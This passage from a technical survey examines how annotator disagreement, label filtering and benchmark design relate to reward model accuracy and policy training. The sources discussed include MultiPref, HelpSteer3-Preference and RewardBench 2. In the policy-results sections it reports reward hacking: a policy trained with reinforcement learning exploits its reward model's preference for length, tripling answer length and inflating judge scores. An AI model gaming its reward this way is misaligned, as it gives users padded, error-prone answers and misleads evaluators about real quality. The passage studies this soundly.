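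The pairs most likely to reflect divided taste are those on which annotators significantly preferred opposite answers. These make up 74 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs (15%) and 69 of the 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also found that strong preferences were more consistent. For the remaining diverging pairs, the coding shows that reasonable people could disagree, but not that the same people would disagree in the same way if asked again. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defends disagreement over preferences as human variation but acknowledges that distinguishing it from error is still difficult in practice.

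### What standard reward models do with split pairs

In theory, a Bradley-Terry reward model should give two responses similar rewards when annotators are split over which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every annotator's individual label, then recorded the probability each model assigned to its higher-scored response winning.

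| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly diverging | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

When trained on majority labels, the MultiPref model is slightly more confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones, with probabilities that correspond to margins of about 1.37 and 1.30 points. Training on all the labels lowers its confidence nearly as much on agreed pairs as on diverging ones. The model seems to have learned that annotators disagree in general, but not which pairs they disagree about.

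Both versions give smaller margins to pairs that annotators agree are ties, so they can partly detect when two answers are about equally good. That doesn't help when two answers differ sharply in a way some people like and others dislike. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is, though they warn that such signals are noisy and confounded. The signal is misleading for strongly diverging pairs, where agreement is low even though individual preferences are strong.

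The standard models matched 65% to 68% of individual annotators' labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small margin predicts that annotators will disagree. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. The standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so small margins did not predict disagreement.

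Replacing the annotators with a language model doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues' language model judge picked a winner on 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. Labels from such a judge could look consistent while hiding disagreement among people.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the difference between two answers' rewards follows a normal distribution:

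$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for an annotator's tendency to judge similar answers similarly. Zhang and colleagues set it during training from the share of annotators who declared a tie. They cut the distribution into five regions. A difference within 0.5 of zero means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 a slight preference for either answer, and anything larger a significant preference. The area of each region is the predicted share of annotators who will give that label, and training brings these shares closer to the actual votes.

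If two answers have equal mean scores and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will declare a tie. If the standard deviation is instead 2, it predicts that 20% will declare a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers. A single-score model would give a margin of zero in both cases.

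Zhang and colleagues flag diverging pairs by computing $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$, with $\lambda$ tuned on separate data. A low value means the spread is large compared with the gap between the means. This method raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Accuracy was 66.4% and 68.4%, respectively, about the same as the standard models'.

The classification version works only on HelpSteer2, because it needs a score for each answer. It predicts what share of annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. An answer that half the annotators score 1 and half score 5 has the same average as one that everybody scores 3, but the predicted shares differ. The model prefers the answer with the higher expected score and uses the joint probability of the extreme scores, 1 and 5, to flag disagreement. It reached 65.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.648, which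 means it would rank a diverging pair as more likely to show disagreement than a comparison pair about 65% of the time. This is better than guessing but too weak to replace repeated annotation.

An earlier mean-and-variance method that used only wins and losses did worse, with accuracies of 53.3% and 57.4%. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that wins and losses alone cannot determine the spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs set a scale, which may partly explain their better results.

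Fang and colleagues instead add two labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are −1 and 1 and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its quality must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Chances of 69% and 31% would give the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

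They also trained reward models on MultiPref, optimized a small language model against them, and measured the results with a larger gold reward model. In best-of-n sampling, a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares performed about as well as one trained on majority labels. Under PPO, the policy trained against the majority-label model quickly got worse. This fits the difference between best-of-n and PPO, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and PPO also uses their size.

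However, a plain mean-and-variance model trained on vote shares also failed quickly under PPO, so preserving the votes was not enough. The version with added threshold labels stayed stable, but those labels came from another reward model or a language model judge, so some of the benefit may come from that model's knowledge. The gold reward model also gives each answer a single score, which can't show whether a minority of users ended up worse off.

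### The same agreement rate, different remedies

Suppose each annotator picks the wrong answer to arithmetic problems 20% of the time through carelessness, while for birthday poems, 80% of people always prefer the rhymed version and 20% always prefer the unrhymed one. In both categories, two annotators would agree 68% of the time, and a reward model that always picks the more popular answer would match 80% of individual labels.

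For arithmetic, a majority vote of three raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 89.6%, and a policy trained on those labels can improve for everyone. For the poems, the same vote makes the labels more uniform by hiding more of the minority's preferences. A policy optimized hard against the resulting reward model might stop writing unrhymed poems, which would leave a fifth of users worse off even though the reward model was right about the majority.

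*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting mistakes and clarifying the task when disagreement is noise, but recording and analysing disagreement that stems from people's beliefs and experiences. Helping annotators check facts is one way to correct mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without language model tools reproduced verified labels less reliably than a language model guided by human curation did, particularly on objective tasks. Where tastes differ, a developer could have the model ask what the user wants, or choose a consistent policy and accept that some users will dislike it.

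Automatic evaluation can penalize models for refusing or for asking for clarification. Zhang and colleagues used their classification model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judge scores answers to real users' requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. On six of the underspecified prompts, a model asked for clarification, and that response lost five times.

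A developer can't tell from an agreement rate alone which remedy a category needs, but asking the same annotators some of the questions twice would help. The careless arithmetic annotators would make the same choice again only 68% of the time, while the poetry readers would do so every time.

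## HelpSteer3-Preference: agreement, accuracy and policy results for four kinds of task

The agreement figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 pool all kinds of prompt. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report agreement separately for general requests, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), code, and languages other than English. They also trained a reward model on each subset and optimized policies against three reward models, so their results are relevant to both accuracy and overoptimization. Of the four reward models trained on single subsets, the one whose subset had the highest agreement was the least accurate on one benchmark and the most accurate on the other.

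### How NVIDIA collected the labels

The dataset has 40,476 pairs of answers: 18,638 general, 8,857 code, 8,063 multilingual and 4,918 STEM. Seventeen language models wrote the answers, and the two in each pair always came from different models. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. The data-labelling company Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, STEM and code subsets, and the translation company Translated supplied them for the multilingual subset. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. General annotators had no comparable requirement.

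Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so they could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. They could search the web but not use language models. For code, they were also instructed to consider whether the answer had enough comments and followed an established coding style.

Wang and colleagues then dropped every pair that any annotator had rejected as invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept only the three scores closest together, and they dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. The published preference is the average of the three scores, rounded to a whole number.

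### What the filter does to kappa

After this filtering, weighted kappa is 0.896 for general requests, 0.894 for STEM, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for the multilingual subset. These values are a poor measure of how much annotators originally disagreed in each category, because the filter removes much of that disagreement.

Suppose five people score a pair −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3. The filter keeps the last three scores, so the published preference is 2 for the second answer. The published data doesn't show that two people found the first answer much better. The limit on spread can never remove a pair with five scores, because at least three of them must fall on the same side of zero, and scores on one side differ by at most two points.

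With three annotators, the filter drops more pairs, but the pairs it keeps look just as consistent. If three people chose their scores at random, the filter would keep 60 of the 216 possible combinations. Among these, the squared distance between two annotators' scores averages 1.47, against 8.6 expected by chance, so kappa would be 1 − 1.47/8.6, or 0.83. Random scoring would therefore produce a kappa not far below the published ones. The share of pairs dropped, here 72%, would reveal that the scores were random, but Wang and colleagues don't report that share for each subset.

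Real annotators do much better than this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) applied the same limit on spread to an earlier dataset. This removed only 10% of pairs but raised kappa from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.843. Also removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The HelpSteer3-Preference figures include such pairs, so 0.843 is the fairest comparison. The 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues measured for HelpSteer2 is not comparable, because they kept all the annotations and inferred preferences from separate helpfulness scores.

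The multilingual kappa may be lower because these annotators used the ends of the scale less than the others did, rather than because they disagreed more. Kappa falls when scores vary less, as with HelpSteer2's coherence scores. The published multilingual preferences have a standard deviation of 1.70, compared with 2.04 for general requests. The kappas and standard deviations together imply that the squared difference between two annotators' scores averages roughly 0.9 in both subsets. If the multilingual preferences were as spread out as the general ones, their kappa would be about 0.90.

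Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the milder multilingual preferences. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Neither reason fits all the data, since preferences were mild in HelpSteer2-Preference, which Scale AI also annotated, and strong for the code prompts, which also came from ShareGPT.

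### Two benchmarks with checked answers

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on two benchmarks whose labels depend mainly on whether an answer is correct, so disagreement among annotators puts little or no limit on measured accuracy. If agreement still predicted accuracy, the likely reason would be that the reward model had learned more from consistent labels.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built the first benchmark, *RM-Bench*. For code and mathematics, they had GPT-4o write several answers to each problem, then used unit tests or known solutions to pick one right and one wrong answer. For chat, they planted factual errors in good answers and had people check both versions. For safety, the right response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that only sounds alarming.

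Each answer comes in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with headings, bold type and lists), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer does. In one example, a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48, a copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" at 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence at 4.66.

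In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built 350 pairs of answers in a similar way from hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They argue that crowd workers can't reliably check such answers and may choose the one that looks more plausible or is longer.

### Accuracy by training subset

The table compares the four Bradley-Terry reward models that Wang and colleagues trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each on a single subset. The third column shows how much longer the preferred answers in each subset were, on average, than the rejected ones.

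| Training subset | Weighted kappa | Extra length of preferred answers | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.896 | 8.7% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 0.894 | 10.6% | 78.4% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code | 0.897 | 19.4% | 73.5% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 0.857 | 3.6% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 69.4% |

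On RM-Bench, the models rank in the reverse order of their kappas, and the multilingual model's 82.4% is the highest score of any conventional reward model in the paper. On JudgeBench, the code model ranks first. Neither ranking is strong evidence, because three of the kappas are within 0.003 of each other and the best and worst JudgeBench scores differ by only 11 of 350 pairs.

RM-Bench also has no multilingual category. The multilingual model's score therefore measures how well preferences about answers in Chinese, Korean, French and other languages carry over to different tasks, not how accurate the model is on the kind of task its annotators judged. Code is the only subset with a directly matching category in both benchmarks.

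The code model did poorly on code problems. It scored 65.5% on those in RM-Bench, a little above the general model's 63.1% but below the multilingual model's 66.8% and the STEM model's 68.5%, even though the STEM and multilingual annotators had instructions to skip tasks that required programming. On JudgeBench's coding problems, the code model scored 54.8%, but there are only 42 pairs, so the standard error is nearly eight points. The model got 23 pairs right, compared with 28 for the STEM model and an expected 21 from guessing. Almost 9,000 pairs with highly consistent labels gave the code model no visible advantage in recognizing correct code, though the results don't establish that the code labels did any harm.

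The code subset was still useful, since Wang and colleagues' model scored 78.5% on RM-Bench when they trained it on all four subsets together and 76.6% when they left out the code subset.

### Consistent about what?

Wang and colleagues attribute the code model's weak results to their own guidelines, which told annotators to value comments and coding style. The code problems in both benchmarks have a right answer and a wrong one, and neither comments nor style affects which is right. An annotator who chose a well-commented program over one without comments was following the guidelines, and a second annotator would probably agree.

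The accuracy scores fit this explanation. The code model was the most accurate of the four when the right answer had the more elaborate style and the least accurate when the wrong one did. Its accuracy differed by 42 points between the two cases, compared with 6.5 points for the multilingual model. Across the four subsets, the extra length of preferred answers predicts this difference better than kappa does, although four subsets are too few to separate length from their other differences. Under the guidelines, length should not normally affect the ranking, and the shorter answer should win a tie. Longer answers still won more often, perhaps because they contained more useful information.

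Length also explains most of the difference between the multilingual model and the "English" reward model, which Wang and colleagues trained on the general, STEM and code subsets together. When both answers had the same style, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 85.4% and 85.7%. But when a concise right answer was paired with a detailed wrong one instead of a concise wrong one, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

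Annotators can also agree on a winner without agreeing on whether it is correct. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the catalogue page for the dataset, shows an example in which a user wants a JavaScript program to encrypt text. The program should reverse the words, reverse the letters in each word, and then insert the word's first letter between each pair of letters. The first answer turns "cat" into "ttatc" because it inserts the first letter of the reversed word. The second answer skips the insertion and returns "tac". Three annotators preferred the first answer, with scores of −1, −3 and −2, so the pair passes the filter.

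In the written feedback on that answer, however, one annotator says it inserts the wrong letter, and another calls the code fully correct. A third wrongly says it doesn't reverse the words or letters. The preference label is probably right, since the second answer is clearly incomplete. But the three scores would have been just as consistent if the annotators had overlooked a serious bug.

A later project, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the reasons behind a preference contain information missing from the preference itself. It used a language model to extract specific criteria, such as accuracy or readability, from written feedback on the same prompts and answers. It kept a criterion only if every annotator of that answer had mentioned something similar, which left about 100,000 of an initial 1.2 million. The matching was deliberately strict, but annotators evidently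 often noticed different things. Reward models trained to judge one stated criterion at a time reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench.

The starting model can matter more than the labels, too. Wang and colleagues also trained two generative reward models, which write a critique before they give a score. Both used the labels from all four subsets, but one started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the other from a smaller model derived from it, with additional training in reasoning. The one trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 61.0% on RM-Bench code and 45.2% on JudgeBench coding, while the one trained from the smaller model scored 75.0% and 76.2%. Annotator agreement can't account for any of this difference because the labels were the same.

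### Policies trained against three reward models

For the second link, from reward model accuracy to the policy, Wang and colleagues optimized Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against the English and multilingual reward models and an older NVIDIA one. They used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an alternative to PPO. The policy generated four answers to each prompt, and training made an answer more likely if its reward exceeded the average of the other three.

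HelpSteer3-Preference tested the policies on Arena Hard and WildBench. In Arena Hard, a language model judge compares a policy's answers to 500 difficult prompts with an older GPT-4 model's answers. WildBench has separate scores for five kinds of task.

| | Starting policy | English reward model | Multilingual reward model | Older reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's RM-Bench accuracy | – | 79.9% | 82.4% | 70.7% |
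| Arena Hard | 62.4 | 87.0 | 69.8 | 80.7 |
| WildBench, overall | 52.5 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| Creative tasks | 55.5 | 65.0 | 58.7 | 63.6 |
| Planning and reasoning | 54.1 | 60.8 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Data analysis and mathematics | 48.2 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 53.4 |
| Information and advice | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Coding and debugging | 51.7 | 62.0 | 54.7 | 57.6 |
| Mean answer length on Arena Hard, in characters | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 | 3,558 |

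The reward model with the highest RM-Bench accuracy produced the smallest gains in every row. The older reward model, almost 12 points less accurate, produced much larger gains. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance, but that correlation doesn't hold for these three models.

The WildBench gains also don't follow any obvious order of agreement. With the English reward model, coding improved by 10.3 points and creative tasks by 9.5, although people would presumably agree more about working code than about stories. Data analysis and mathematics, where many answers can be checked, improved by only 4.3 points. Wang and colleagues think their dataset may contain too few tasks of this kind. They didn't train a policy against any of the reward models for general requests, STEM or code alone, so we can't credit the coding gain to the high kappa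 of the code subset.

The training runs also differed. Each policy trained on the prompts that went with its reward model, so the multilingual policy trained on prompts in other languages. The best English policy came after 430 steps, the multilingual one after 90 and the older reward model's after 100. The last two used the same learning rate and a similar number of steps, so the short run alone doesn't explain the small multilingual gain. At that learning rate, the policy trained against the English reward model collapsed at around step 140, and the researchers had to restart with a lower rate. The multilingual run was too short to show whether it would have collapsed too.

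### Better answers or longer ones?

The English reward model's gain of 24.6 points on Arena Hard is far outside the margin of error, which is at most 2.5 points for either score, so the judge clearly favours the new answers. But those answers are also more than three times as long as the old ones and average 9.0 headings instead of 0.6. In the English training data, preferred answers were only 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones. Wang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning allows the policy to exploit the reward model's preference for length.

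One of their examples is a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The starting policy gives a tune and a short explanation. The policy trained against the English reward model adds an introduction to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing. Some beginners would welcome this, as the researchers point out, and other users can skip it. But the extra material gives the policy more chances to make mistakes. It describes the final note, "A4", as a whole note, when it lasts four eighth notes, or a half note.

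The published scores aren't enough to determine how much of the English policy's total gain comes from style, which could account for a small part of it or most of it. The English policy scored 6.3 points higher than the older reward model's policy, with answers almost three times as long. The older reward model's policy gained 18.3 points with answers only 18% longer, so large gains are possible without very long answers, though it also used many more headings and more bold type. The multilingual policy gained 7.4 points with slightly shorter answers, so length can't explain that improvement.

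Adjusting the judge's scores for style would help. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena Hard, this adjustment raised agreement with a style-adjusted human ranking of models from 94.4% to 98.6%. Unadjusted scores therefore seem to work fairly well for comparing ordinary chatbots, but they may work less well for a policy whose answers have tripled in length. Wang and colleagues give no adjusted score.

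*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested the effect of telling the judge to put accuracy first, using a newer version of Arena Hard and fixed answers from two OpenAI models. The total score moved by only half a point, but the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts. Rerunning the judge with its usual instructions changed the outcome on 21.2%. A stable total can therefore hide many changed verdicts, and the result may not carry over to a policy trained against a reward model that favours length. For the coding tasks, running the programs would be more informative than asking another judge, because it would show whether the 10.3-point gain came from code that works or from code with a longer explanation.

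### What agreement predicted

High agreement did not ensure that a reward model could recognize correct answers, even in the category its annotators had judged. The four subsets can't show much more than that, because three have nearly the same kappa and the fourth differs from them in its vendor, annotators, languages and use of the scale, any of which could have affected the results. A proper test would need the raw scores from before filtering, some annotators who worked across several categories, and each reward model's accuracy on new pairs from its own category. The policy results are even weaker evidence about agreement, because the English reward model combines three subsets. They show that a reward model can be more accurate on a benchmark and still produce a policy that a judge rates lower.

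## RewardBench and RewardBench 2: accuracy by category on checked labels

Most reward models learn from preferences, but RewardBench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks from the Allen Institute for AI, take most of their labels from answer keys, programs, written rules or deliberately wrong answers. Their scores by category therefore show where reward models fail for reasons other than inconsistent test labels. On RewardBench 2, most leading models do worst at following precise instructions and at mathematics, where careful people would rarely disagree.

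### Labels in RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 pairs in four categories and added a fifth, Prior Sets, from older preference datasets. The last two columns give the accuracy of two reward models.

| Category | Pairs | What separates the winner from the loser | ArmoRM | Starling-RM-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A much stronger model wrote it, or it has a much higher rating | 96.9% | 96.9% |
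| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly, it answers the prompt, while a polished rival misses the point | 76.8% | 57.2% |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request, or answers one that only sounds harmful | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | It is a correct solution or working code, and the rival contains an error | 97.3% | 88.5% |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | People preferred it | 74.3% | 71.4% |

None of the 20 best open models exceeds 75.3% on Prior Sets, though many exceed 95% on Chat. Inconsistent labels would produce this gap, but they can't explain the low scores on Chat Hard. When the wrong answer addressed a slightly different question, Starling-RM-34B picked the right answer only 31.3% of the time, compared with 91.0% on ordinary pairs from the same source. Random label errors pull accuracy towards 50% but never past it, so the model must usually score the wrong answer higher on these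 pairs.

The Safety labels depend on a policy about when to refuse. UltraRM-13B preferred a refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests but chose correctly on 94.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat showed the opposite pattern, with 93% and 41.6% respectively. A developer who wanted a more cautious or more permissive assistant would reverse some of these labels.

### Six kinds of label in RewardBench 2

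Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts for RewardBench 2. About 70% are unpublished requests from real chatbot users. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which answer is accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
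| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among model solutions, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Written rules on refusals, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | Researchers write questions with several right answers and check them |

For factuality, Malik and colleagues told models to include subtle errors in some answers and collected ordinary mistakes for the rest. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers dropped the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total.

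For precise instructions, all four answers come from the same language model, so they should be about equally good apart from whether they meet the constraint. In mathematics, models solved each problem several times, and the most common answer became the reference. Another language model compared the solutions with the reference, because a program that looks for exact matches can miss equivalent answers with different units or rounding. This model also made mistakes, so people checked every item.

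RewardBench 2 takes its safety rules from an existing dataset, CoCoNot, but leaves out underspecified requests, subjective questions and two other groups of prompts because opinions differ on how a model should respond to them. The omitted prompts resemble some of those on which MultiPref's annotators disagreed. The safety score therefore measures accuracy on the less contested cases.

In the Focus category, the wrong answers respond to versions of the prompt that a language model has slightly altered. For a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one wrong answer describes how the bombings affected postwar international relations. RewardBench 2 checked that this method works but did not check every item.

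A typical Ties question asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would push a policy to say "red" every time. Ties is the only domain where the size of score differences matters.

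### Why disagreement in training sets no ceiling here

Only inconsistent test labels create an accuracy ceiling, and labels from a program or an answer key are consistent.

Suppose that 60% of the annotators who label a training set prefer the correct solution to each mathematics problem. Two of them would agree on only 52% of pairs, and no model could match more than 60% of their individual labels. But a reward model that learned the majority's preference would always rank the correct solution first, scoring 100% against an answer key. Disagreement could still lower the model's accuracy by making that preference harder to learn from a limited number of labels.

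Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, give an example of a model outperforming human annotators. They had a language model write two long factual answers to each prompt and then added errors to one of them. Human annotators picked the answer without the added errors 76.8% of the time. GPT-4o did so 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 81% when it could also check facts on the web. The annotators' mistakes did not limit GPT-4o's measured accuracy, because the labels came from the researchers who had added the errors.

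RewardBench 2's four-way format also changes what a score means. A reward model that guesses puts the right answer first 25% of the time, compared with 50% on pairs. Scores from the two formats are therefore not directly comparable, but the Bradley-Terry model allows a rough conversion. If the right answer has odds of $o$ to 1 against any single wrong answer, its chance of beating all three is

$$\frac{o}{o+3}.$$

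Even odds give a four-way score of 25%, which is chance. A four-way score of 66.3% corresponds to odds of about 5.9 to 1, or 85.5% accuracy on pairs, and a score of 41.9% corresponds to about 68%. The conversion assumes all items in a domain are equally hard, which they surely aren't.

### Scores by domain

These are five of the best models that Malik and colleagues tested. LMUnit, Gemini and Claude are language model judges, and the other two are conventional reward models.

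| Model | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 76.5 |
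| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 76.5 |

All five models do worst on precise instructions, and four do second worst on mathematics. Labels in these domains are the hardest to dispute, so the models must score low mostly because they fail to work out which responses are correct. Mathematics is Gemini 2.5 Pro's best domain, which suggests that a model able to solve the problems can also recognize the right solution.

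Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting models on the same combined set of labels, and the results also suggest that the starting model's ability matters. In mathematics, the reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model that is good at the subject, scored 71.6%. The one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times the size, scored 69.9%, and the one built on the 8B version of Llama scored 61.7%.

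In other domains the training data mattered more. Reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.4% on factuality and 76.2% on focus with one set of labels, and 62.5% and 92.3% with another.

Scores had risen further by June 2026. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language model judges a set of instructions for each domain, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written based on 100 items from that domain. They tested the judges on the remaining items, excluding Ties. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average accuracy rose from 68.3% to 86.8% with its own instructions. Skywork's model averages slightly less, 84.7%, over the same five domains on the full benchmark.

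DeepSeek's accuracy on precise instructions rose from 45.0% to 76.1%, although this was still its weakest domain and only 60 prompts remained for the test. The model itself had not changed, so it could evidently already check many of the constraints, but it didn't do so reliably, or didn't give them enough weight, until the instructions told it to. "Missing ability" therefore includes failing to use an ability the model already has.

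Accuracy on Safety rose almost as much, from 68.0% to 96.4%, probably for a different reason. Without instructions, the judge may have applied a different standard for refusals, and the instructions gave it the benchmark's standard.

### Artefacts and remaining label errors

A pair with a correct label can still be a poor test of a reward model. The reward model ArmoRM scored 97.3% on RewardBench's Reasoning category, which weights code and mathematics equally, so it must have scored at least 94.6% on each. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model on a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It scored 71% on mathematics and 54% on programming, where guessing gives 50%.

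Both benchmarks have checked labels, but they pair different kinds of answers. In Frick and colleagues' benchmark, the right and wrong answers come from the same language model, which wasn't told to make mistakes. RewardBench's mathematics pairs set a human reference solution against a model's wrong one, so a reward model could separate many of them by style without following the mathematics. Nobody has shown that ArmoRM does this, but its drop of more than 20 points is reason to suspect it. Annotators with an answer key would agree almost perfectly on both sets, so their agreement rate couldn't predict which set is harder.

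The same problem affects comparisons between domains in RewardBench 2. When Malik and colleagues built factuality items only from natural mistakes, reward models were less accurate on them than on items with deliberately introduced errors. The Focus domain might also become much harder if its wrong answers strayed less from the prompt.

RewardBench is also too easy for the best judges. Findeis and colleagues found that agreement with its labels was close to 100% on some subsets. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores correlated less strongly for other groups' models than for their own. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

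Focus probably has few wrong labels. Skywork's model matches 98.4% of its labels, so a substantial number could be wrong only if the model made the same mistakes. Factuality is more at risk because two language models can make the same mistake. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared language model judges with human annotators and found that the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people. When one of these judges contradicted the human label, another did so 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checks, though many of the wrong answers in Factuality also came from models instructed to make errors.

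High accuracy on a fixed test may not carry over to unusual answers, either. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for pairs of answers on which two reward models disagreed most and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which answer was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in the table above, came last of ten, and the judge agreed with it in only 24.9% of cases. One of the two models must lose each comparison, so the ten models averaged about 50%, and a score below that doesn't mean a model is worse than guessing. But a single judge's bias would have to be large to explain a score as low as 24.9%.

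### Human agreement next to accuracy

A test of whether agreement predicts accuracy would ideally use both figures for every category. Three benchmarks come close to providing them, but none reports agreement by category.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tested eight language model judges on 5,211 pairs of answers to prompts that combine text and images. Three annotators judged each item that had no answer key or whose key covered only the final answer.

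| Category | Source of the labels | Human agreement | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | Majority of three annotators | 75% unanimous (pooled) | 63.5% |
| Knowledge | Answer key, then three experts | 75% unanimous (pooled) | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | Answer key, then three experts | 75% unanimous (pooled) | 68.9% |
| General preference | Majority of three annotators | 75% without disagreement | 69.0% |
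| Coding | Reference code | – | 65.1% |
| Social bias | "Unclear" is always the right answer | – | 94.5% |
| Toxicity | Labels from an earlier dataset | – | 60.6% |
| Short visual questions | Answer key | – | 87.2% |

When three annotators are unanimous on 75% of yes-or-no judgements, two of them agree about 83% of the time on average. That figure covers all the correctness judgements together, so it can't explain why accuracy differs by ten points between general correctness and knowledge. The figure for preferences isn't directly comparable because it uses a three-way scale that includes ties.

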